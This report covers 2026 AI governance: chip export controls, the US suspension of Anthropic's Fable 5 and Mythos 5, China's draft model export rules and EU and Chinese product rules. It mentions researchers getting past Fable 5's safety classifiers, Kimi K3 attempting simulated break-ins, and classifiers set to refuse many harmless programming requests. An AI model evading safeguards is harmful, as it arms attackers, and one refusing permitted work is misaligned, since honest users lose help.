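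The US Commerce Department began investigating the Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American officials inspected the company with the Singapore police. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation but has not disclosed any charges. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), has hired an American law firm to oversee a count of its chips.

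BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion without saying that any had occurred, so the case is weak evidence of how many chips reached China. More than a year passed between the inspection and the listing, which is good evidence that enforcement was slow.

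Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, criticized the listing, telling reporters that it lacked a designation extending the restrictions to foreign-made goods and so would hardly affect Megaspeed's purchases of chips from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says the worldwide rule for advanced chips covers those purchases anyway. That seems right for the most powerful chips, so the likely gap is in weaker ones.

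Renting chips abroad may have given China more computing power than smuggling has, much of it without an obvious breach of the law. Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh cites no published method for either figure, and both predate any effect of the new rule. If the share reached a quarter, Chinese companies would be using one chip abroad for every three at home. If chips inside China make up about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, as Epoch AI's customs-based estimate suggests, Chinese companies could then use about 13 per cent.

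### Whether the controls have slowed China

China would almost certainly have more chips without the controls. Before the October 2023 rule, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue from China and the other countries the rule affected. China's share of the world's AI compute is now about 10 per cent. That share might have fallen anyway because American spending has grown so fast, though hardly by that much. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money.

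The effect on models is smaller and harder to establish. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap in chips would suggest a longer delay. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a country with one seventh as much would be about 14 months behind. The comparison is rough because nobody knows how Chinese companies divide their chips between training and inference. But it suggests that Chinese developers have made up for much of the shortage by using their chips efficiently, renting more abroad and learning from foreign models.

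Some Chinese companies may also have used chips that the rules forbid them to buy. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The claim has no independent confirmation. If he is right, the controls have serious gaps, but the strength of recent Chinese models is also poor evidence that China can do without American chips.

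Supporters of the controls are concerned about military power as well as commercial rivalry. Since 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has justified the controls as a way to limit China's ability to buy and make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". Chips that train a shopping assistant can also train a system that analyses satellite images or finds flaws in an enemy's software, so BIS can't rely on a buyer's civilian purpose to rule out military use.

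A few hundred chips are enough for many military systems, and a government can give its army first claim on whatever the country has. No export control will keep such small quantities out of China. The military case for controls is much stronger for frontier models, which take tens of thousands of chips to train and have quickly become better at hacking. Delaying China's development of such models by even a few months could give defenders time to repair their systems.

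### Could the chips themselves enforce the rules?

BIS can't send an inspector to every data centre, so some supporters of export controls want chips whose location can be checked remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes five milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server, which rules out mainland China. An owner can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. Nvidia has developed location software that customers can choose to install.

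Location checks would make smuggling riskier if owners can't extract the key. They would not detect a Chinese customer who rents the chip over a network, so the new data-centre control relies on customer checks instead.

Other proposals would make a chip slow down or stop unless it regularly received a digital licence. The US government could then enforce conditions after a sale, but foreign buyers would have to accept that it could switch off their data centres. That risk could persuade them to look for another supplier, even if the mechanism worked as intended. Nvidia opposes such switches, and Chinese regulators summoned the company in July 2025 over suspected security risks in its H20 chip.

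### Substitutes and bystanders

Critics argue that the controls have done this in China. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says selling more chips there would benefit the United States. DeepSeek plans to train its next major model, due in 2027, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950. Huawei said the chip would perform about 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, half as many as an H100.

Huawei has had more trouble making enough chips than making fast ones. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If each had matched an H100, together they would have had less than a third of the New Carlisle site's computing power. Kessler had a political interest in giving a low number, and Huawei has had time to expand production since. But the United States also restricts the memory and manufacturing equipment that Huawei needs, and Singh notes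 that other large Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia's software for training.

Beijing was trying to become self-sufficient in chips well before the 2022 controls, but the controls gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to follow that policy. Selling them the H20 or H200 would weaken that reason and immediately give them more compute, though the gain in compute is much easier to predict.

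The controls burden third countries, whatever the effect on China. A Malaysian company that wants to run assistants for local hospitals must now apply for a licence, while an American cloud company can install the same chips nearby and only has to ensure that its supplier files monthly reports. That favours assistants hosted by American companies over local ones. Holland & Knight also warn of immediate disruption for chip designers in Israel, a close American ally, because they can't qualify as "authorized" and need individual approval from BIS.

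BIS can answer that it requires a licence rather than banning the chips, and that it chose the five countries because of real concerns about diversion. It will consider each government's own export controls when it reviews applications, so a country can improve its companies' chances. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their imports of AI chips. But getting a licence takes time and lawyers, which is harder for a small operator than for Microsoft. BIS may also add more countries to the list, so a Kenyan operator that needs no licence today might need one for its next order.

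## How governments restrict access to finished models

Operators need models as well as chips, and governments have begun to restrict models too. In June 2026 the United States used export law to bar foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. In October China proposed requiring its companies to get a licence before sending their most advanced models abroad.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

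On 2 June, the Trump administration issued an executive order that provided for a 30-day government review of new models' hacking abilities before release (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). Developers could choose whether to take part.

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

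On 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

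Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software weaknesses. How much this mattered is disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses, and that the method did not unlock any of the abilities that distinguish Mythos 5. It also reports that government testers consider Anthropic's safeguards extraordinarily strong. The Commerce Department did not publish its own assessment with the order, so outsiders have had to rely mostly on the company's account.

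Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports two other explanations for the order. One is a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The other is a suspicion that the administration was continuing an older quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

The government had no agreed standard for how serious a bypass must be before it intervenes. Anthropic has since proposed one with four criteria: how much ability the bypass unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June bypass would score low on the first criterion. But Anthropic designed the scale after that bypass and has an interest in the result.

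In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed unavailable despite its stronger safeguards, presumably because officials could vet a short list of Mythos users but not the general public. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

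Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the company had also agreed to security commitments.

### An untested legal claim

The June letter was an *is-informed letter*, which BIS uses to tell a single company that particular exports need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. They usually concern particular buyers, but this one covered all foreigners worldwide.

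The June letter also contradicted BIS's earlier opinions on remote access by treating the use of a model through an API as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that those opinions did not count remote use of cloud software as an export unless the customer also received technology or source code. Mayer Brown adds that the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule had covered model weights, so this may also have been the first time BIS controlled a model itself, rather than its weights.

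The letter gave two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Both legal grounds have weaknesses. The 2018 act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, but the letter did not name such an item. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the order also covered people from elsewhere, such as a Canadian accountant. The Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed, casts the same doubt on BIS's authority here as on its November chip rule. In the government's favour, Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported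 hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. In its complaint, quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company argued that the government had exceeded its powers. It also called Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days, "integral to building and operating its platform".

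Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The Commerce Department therefore withdrew the order without a court ruling on it, and could issue a similar order to any developer.

### China's draft

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries opened an ordinary public consultation on adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. According to the commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026), 23 of them concern AI. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six of these as prohibited and 17 as restricted. Exporters would need a licence for the restricted technologies.

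For large models, the restricted list covers core technology such as weights, source code and architecture. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a model falls under this entry if it meets any of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, about a fifth of what Grok 4 needed.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

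Accounts of the draft disagree on how the tests combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, describes the rule as covering models trained on "important data" that also pass the size or ranking test. Chinese regulators use the term for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the two law firms that summarise the ministry's annex of criteria, both treat important data as a separate reason for restricting a model.

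The law firms are probably right. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe exceptions to the data test, for example when important data make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data and the developer meets several other conditions. They add that a model that qualifies for an exception can still fall under the other tests. On this reading, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters are enough to bring it under the rules, whatever data Moonshot used.

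Models will often meet the size test well before they meet the compute test. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, on 30 trillion tokens. The model meets the size test, but at six operations per active parameter per token, its training takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the compute threshold. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

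The ranking test differs because a model can drop out of the top ten when competitors release better ones. A foreign customer might wait a few months and then get the model without a licence, but by then it would no longer be among the best.

The draft restricts much less than those thresholds suggest, because it targets the transfer of technology out of China. The ministry's spokesperson explained this principle to the state news agency Xinhua (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). Selling access to a restricted model through an API, a website or an app does not count as exporting it. Installing the model on servers abroad does count, though companies that use their own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence, as could open-source releases. Technology that is already public would be exempt.

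| How the model reaches a foreign user | US order of June 2026 | China's draft of October 2026, for restricted models |
|---|---|---|
| API, website or app | Licence needed | No licence |
| Weights in the developer's own data centre abroad | Licence needed | Automatic licence possible |
| Weights in a foreign customer's data centre | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| New weights that anyone may download | Did not arise, as Anthropic keeps its weights | Automatic licence possible |
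| Weights that are already public | Did not arise | Exempt |

Companies would still have to apply for an automatic licence, and nobody outside the ministry knows how automatic approval would be. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Shivam (2026) reports that the ministry promises immediate clearance when a company files. He also cites Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who warns that the new requirements could delay or prevent deals between Chinese developers and global cloud providers.

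One part has been in force since 16 October. Exporters must register with the ministry before they transfer or license any of the listed technologies abroad, and they must name the recipient, country, purpose and expected price. This gives officials a record of such deals before they have any new power to refuse them.

The consultation closed on 15 November. In early December, Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the new rules as a proposal.

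### What a government can take back

Anthropic disabled Fable 5 within hours of receiving the letter. No government could get a model disabled this way once its weights are public, and governments can have little time to act before then. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. The British and American testing institutes published their joint assessment on the 23rd. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model completed the simulated network break-in once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

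The two governments could warn people about Kimi K3 but had no authority over Moonshot. Beijing had that authority until the weights came out. The Chinese draft would make its use routine by requiring a licence before publication. The exemption for public technology reflects the fact that there is little point in acting after publication.

The exemption for APIs also makes sense for Beijing, because foreign customers keep paying while the weights stay in China, where officials can still order the company to cut off foreign access. In July, Chinese authorities talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. A hospital abroad that uses a Chinese API would therefore be about as exposed to losing access as Anthropic's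 foreign customers were in June.

The US government has weaker tools against Chinese open-weight models. The Straits Times lists potential US sanctions among the uncertainties facing China's AI industry. Sanctions could stop American cloud companies from hosting the models, which would hurt Z.AI because it sells through Amazon Web Services. They could also deter large companies that do business in the US from using the models, but they would not remove copies people have already downloaded.

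### Approved customers and early review

A government or developer can limit a model to vetted customers instead of blocking it outright. Anthropic did this with an early version of Mythos in April 2026, before any government order. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer announced a similar release at the government's request. Its models went first to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Mayer Brown does not name the developer, but it was evidently OpenAI, since Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the administration had extended the restrictions to GPT-5.6.

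The company called this a short-term step, but by late 2026 vetting had become a standard way to sell models with strong hacking abilities, such as GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos 5.2.

Developers who also offer a public version have to decide how much to block. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to refuse many requests that are probably harmless, so a user who gets slightly past the limit should still reach only harmless material. The unnecessary refusals affect honest programmers and unvetted security staff.

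Defenders outside the United States are likely to wait longest for access. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 in June were American ones that run or protect critical infrastructure. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it was still negotiating with the US government over access for its international partners. A power company in an allied country may need the model as much as one in Ohio does, but it has to persuade the US government as well as the developer.

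Vetting customers depends on knowing what a model can do, so governments want to test models before release. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It has also promised staff to work alongside the testers, computing power for government research and quick notice of serious bypasses. These promises are voluntary, like the review scheme of 2 June, but developers have a strong reason to volunteer because the Commerce Department can halt their best products at short notice.

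Anthropic wants Congress to replace this arrangement with a law. It agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process with the same rules for every developer. Graylin and Rosenwasser agree that the United States should regulate at home, and point out that China already requires a security assessment before any public release. They concede that heavy rules can slow a young industry and protect established companies. With a law, customers would at least know what could make them lose access to their model, which the June letter did not explain.

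### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The Commerce Department acted because it thought Anthropic's safeguards were too easy to get around. Three months earlier, the Pentagon had punished the company for insisting on limits against using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon had demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Until then, according to DW, Anthropic had been the only AI company with clearance for confidential military work.

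The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how, on 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even for non-military work. This ban could have hurt Anthropic far more than the loss of its military sales, because many large companies do some defence work and would have had to choose between that work and Anthropic.

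Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might tamper with its software if the company disliked a military operation. The armed forces kept using Claude, so they don't seem to have been very worried about this. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reports that the military relied on it heavily to choose targets in Iran.

A judge temporarily blocked the measures and then ruled for Anthropic in late August, calling the government's record of reasons "slim". Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) notes that a narrower case about a different procurement rule was still before an appeals court in Washington.

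The quarrel makes it harder to accept the stated reason for the June order, and Just Security reports speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 are evidence against this. OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment, so officials had no comparable grudge against it, but they still asked it to limit the model's release.

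### How customers and allies responded

Competitors used the June order in their marketing. On 13 June Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model that companies in any country could run on their own hardware. The next day Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a product free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was a coincidence. They may be right about the advertising, but models take more than a day to build, so Z.ai's and Rio's must have been nearly ready before Lutnick sent his letter.

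Evidence that customers changed suppliers is thinner. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that increase must have happened before June, when price and quality were already drawing customers to Chinese models. OpenRouter's figures also exclude companies that buy directly from a developer or a large cloud provider. Without figures for the weeks before and after 12 June, there is no way to tell how many customers left because of the order.

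The immediate effect was probably small, since few customers can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and they could go back to Anthropic's older models. The order probably had more effect on customers' plans. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. Froman thinks foreign customers now have to choose between American models they could lose at any time and open models, mostly Chinese, that are a step behind.

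The next order could also be easier to carry out. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider controls that establish AI users' nationality. If companies install such checks, Washington could cut off foreigners while Americans keep their access. In June American customers lost the model too, and one of them sued, so an order that spared Americans would meet much less resistance at home.

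Customers who turned to Chinese models to escape this risk soon learned that the Chinese government might restrict access too. Shivam reports that Beijing's draft leaves Indian companies that use DeepSeek or Qwen unsure whether they will be able to get future versions.

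## How product regulation changes what is offered where

Even if a model's home country allows it to be exported, the user's government can restrict its sale. Domestic rules can delay an assistant's release, remove some of its functions, or allow it on laptops but not on phones, though they rarely block it entirely.

### Approvals, costs, bans and fines

Some governments require approval before launch. In China, companies must pass a security assessment and register before they offer most chatbots to the public. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone 16 days after the rules took effect in August 2023, so a domestic company that prepares well does not have to wait long. Foreign companies may find the process harder. Apple said in June 2026 that its new assistant would not be available in China while the company worked through local requirements, according to The Straits Times' *Apple delays Siri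 AI for iPhone users in the EU*.

Other rules allow a launch but make it more expensive. The EU requires Apple to give competing assistants the same access to the iPhone that its own assistant has. Apple proposed to build the necessary software over 18 months and launch Siri AI in the meantime. The European Commission refused, and Apple kept Siri AI off European iPhones.

A government can also ban a single function. In August 2025 Illinois prohibited the use of AI to provide therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The makers of Ash, a therapy app, then blocked users in the state and complained that general chatbots remained available. People in distress in Illinois can still talk to ChatGPT, although it was not designed for therapy.

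The prospect of a fine can be enough to keep a product out of a market. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU its coming models that handle images as well as text, because it found the regulatory environment too unpredictable. No regulator had banned the models, but Meta was arguing with data-protection authorities over its use of Europeans' posts for training, and fines for breaching EU data-protection law can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

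### What the EU requires of models

The EU's AI Act lets companies release general-purpose models without prior approval, but it imposes duties that Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists. Every provider must document its model, give certain information to authorities and to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

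These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order corrections and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum is $1.2 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It has few staff for this work, with 36 people in its evaluation unit (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

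Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of binding requests for information that the AI Office sent on 29 August. One covered safety, security and outside testing, and went to developers of some of the most advanced models, among others. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. Campaigners want it to go further, with fines and removal from the market if necessary. So far the Act seems to have given the large developers more paperwork without losing them customers.

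The rules for *high-risk* uses, such as hiring or deciding who gets benefits, could matter more to hospitals and ministries. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The later date would probably apply to a European version of Penda's AI Consult. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that, from 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content.

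ChatGPT has further duties because of its size. Southern's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (31 August 2026) reported that the Commission had designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms. OpenAI had declared about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. According to The Insider's *OpenAI способна настроить ChatGPT в соответствии с требованиями ЕС*, OpenAI has until the end of 2026 to assess and reduce risks to minors, elections and fundamental rights, or face fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover. Christoph Schmon of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, expects users to benefit from more transparency but warns that clumsy changes to ChatGPT's answers could restrict free expression.

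### Which laws have kept assistants out of Europe

Siri AI has been available on Macs in the EU since September 2026, but not on iPhones or iPads. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the largest platforms, can explain the difference. According to the European Commission, companies covered by the DMA must give others the same hardware and software features that their own services use. Heute's *Apple-KI* notes that the EU has classed both the iPhone and the iPad as dominant products. The AI Act cannot explain the difference because it applies to all three devices.

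Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) argues that equal access would let any assistant read messages, make purchases and control other apps, and that attackers could hijack such an assistant to steal passwords. Apple offered to put a protective layer between competing assistants and the phone. A Commission spokesman replied that Apple had asked for an exemption and that withholding Siri AI was its own decision. Apple's security concern is reasonable, since an agent with access to a whole phone can do a lot of damage. But the law allowed the launch on a condition that Apple would not meet on the Commission's timetable.

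Apple asked the EU to repeal the DMA in September 2025 (Apple 2025), so it also has a reason to let its customers feel the delay. Punto Informatico's *Braccio di ferro tra Apple e UE* cites the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman, who thinks Apple hopes frustrated customers will turn against the rules. His best case for a European launch is late March 2027. *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet* confirms that the block was still in place when Apple released the test version of iOS 27.3. The assistant also doesn't support German yet, so many Europeans would have had to wait anyway.

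Data-protection law caused earlier delays. Google launched its Bard chatbot in most of the world in May 2023 but not until July in the EU, after the Irish regulator asked for more information about privacy. Meta postponed its assistant from mid-2024 to March 2025 and then released a version that handled only text.

OpenAI's delays are harder to explain. TechRadar's *Finally, Europe can use ChatGPT Advanced Voice mode without a VPN* reports that the feature reached the EU in October 2024, weeks after American subscribers got it. The Decoder's *OpenAI unlocks video and screen sharing for ChatGPT in Europe* describes a similar delay. Both features arrived before the AI Act's duties on models applied, and people in Switzerland, which is not in the EU, also had to wait for them.

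The same thing happened with Dots, OpenAI's agent that works on its own virtual computer. OpenAI launched it in September 2026, and dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that it reached the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Britain and Switzerland in December. These countries have similar data-protection laws, which makes those laws a likelier cause of the delay than the AI Act, though OpenAI may have wanted to start with fewer users. ChatGPT Wallet, which lets Dots pay for purchases, is still limited to American subscribers. Faisal's *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (2026) reports that similar agents from Meta and Anthropic had not yet reached European consumers.

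EU law has also made an assistant easier to get. In January 2026, Meta removed ChatGPT and other competing assistants from its messaging service WhatsApp but kept its own. mobilenet.cz's *ChatGPT obnovuje přístup k WhatsApp v Evropě* reports that on 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while it investigated whether Meta had abused its market power. ChatGPT returned on 13 July, but only in the European Economic Area, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe* notes. People there can use it without an account.

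| Product | What happened in the EU | Likely legal cause |
|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | Two months late in 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta AI | Postponed to March 2025, then text only | Data protection |
| Siri AI | On Macs, but not on iPhones or iPads | Competition |
| Dots | About two months late in 2026 | Unclear, perhaps data protection |
| ChatGPT on WhatsApp | Restored in July 2026 | Competition |

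None of these delays can be clearly attributed to the AI Act. The Act may still have an effect that is hard to detect, because fines became possible only in August 2026, companies often don't give their reasons, and nobody can count the start-ups that never tried to launch. In an opinion piece for Euronews, Markeviciute (2026) argues that a growing number of technology companies delay or withhold products in the EU. The examples support her claim, but they are stronger evidence about the effects of the EU's older digital laws than about those of the AI Act.

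### Filing and content rules in China

China's rules for generative AI apply to services for the public and exempt research and internal tools. A company must file information about its training data, algorithms and safety controls. It must also keep the service's output within political limits and uphold "core socialist values". Hogue-Spears, in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, counts 346 services that had filed by April 2025, so the rules do not seem to have held back domestic supply much. They do narrow what the assistants will discuss, and Hogue-Spears thinks American companies would refuse some of the content duties.

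Beijing added rules in July 2026 for services that imitate a human personality, such as AI companions. The December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to have a person take over when a user threatened suicide. A small company can add a reminder quickly but would struggle to keep trained staff available day and night.

### American states and Washington

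American states mostly require disclosure. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in China's draft export rules. The largest of these developers must publish their safety plans, and all must report serious incidents to the state. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while the EU could fine a company with a turnover of $40 billion about $1 billion. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Neither state requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, so these laws are unlikely to keep an assistant off the market. Illinois's ban on AI therapy had a more direct effect because it prohibited a service outright.

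Developers fear that each state will set different rules, and many want federal law to override them, which lawyers call *pre-emption*. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI rules by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so pre-emption depends on Congress or the courts. Uuk notes that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI. The new Congress may therefore be reluctant to remove state protections without replacing them with national ones.

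### National bans and company limits

In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the Chinese company claimed that European law did not apply to it. South Korea got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app in February and let downloads resume in April, once the company had changed its privacy practices. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek only from government systems. None of these measures affected people who ran the open weights on their own computers, which does not send their data to DeepSeek's servers.

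AI companies also set their own limits on who can use their products. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by Chinese companies, wherever they operate. This policy resembles the ownership test in the US chip rules, but it is a commercial policy that Anthropic can change without any public procedure.

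### Whether strict rules slow adoption

Strict EU rules do not appear to have greatly slowed the adoption of generative AI. Microsoft estimates that 48.4 per cent of working-age people in Ireland, 47.8 per cent in France and 44.2 per cent in Spain used it in early 2026, compared with 31.3 per cent in the United States. Germany had 31.1 per cent and Italy 30.2 per cent under the same EU laws, so something other than those laws must explain most of the differences between EU countries. Growth from the second half of 2025 was also similar, averaging 2.8 percentage points in the 12 EU countries among Microsoft's top 25, compared with 3.0 in the United States.

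These figures count a Parisian who uses ChatGPT on a phone without Siri AI the same as a New Yorker who has both, so they could easily fail to show a loss of particular functions. They do make a large effect on basic use unlikely, but they predate the Commission's power to fine model providers.

Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in spring 2023. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries before and after the ban. Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while interest in tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. Programmers find such tools more easily than most people do, so the ban may have affected other users for longer.

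The opposite claim is that rules increase the use of assistants by making people trust them more. In a 2025 survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 70 per cent said that AI needs regulation. But about three in five people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with two in five in advanced economies, which generally have stricter rules. The survey can't show what would happen if a country changed its law. Trust in a particular tool may also depend more on the workplace than on legislation. At Penda, officers responded better to warnings after coaching, without any new rule. Surveys of the same people before and after the EU's labelling duties began in August 2026 would test the claim directly.

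### How rules spread, and how companies push back

A large market's rules can spread because companies find one global product cheaper than several local ones, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the *Brussels effect*. Some of the AI Act's duties will probably spread this way. When a developer publishes a training summary for the EU, people elsewhere can read it too, and a developer that adds machine-readable marks to its images for Europeans has little reason to remove them elsewhere. Developers can also use the same safety documents for several regulators. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), but Meta has not.

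However, companies can easily offer different software in different countries, which weakens the effect where compliance would reduce their advantage. Meta reopened WhatsApp to competing assistants only where the Commission had ordered it to, and Apple would rather sell iPhones in Europe without Siri AI than open them to competitors.

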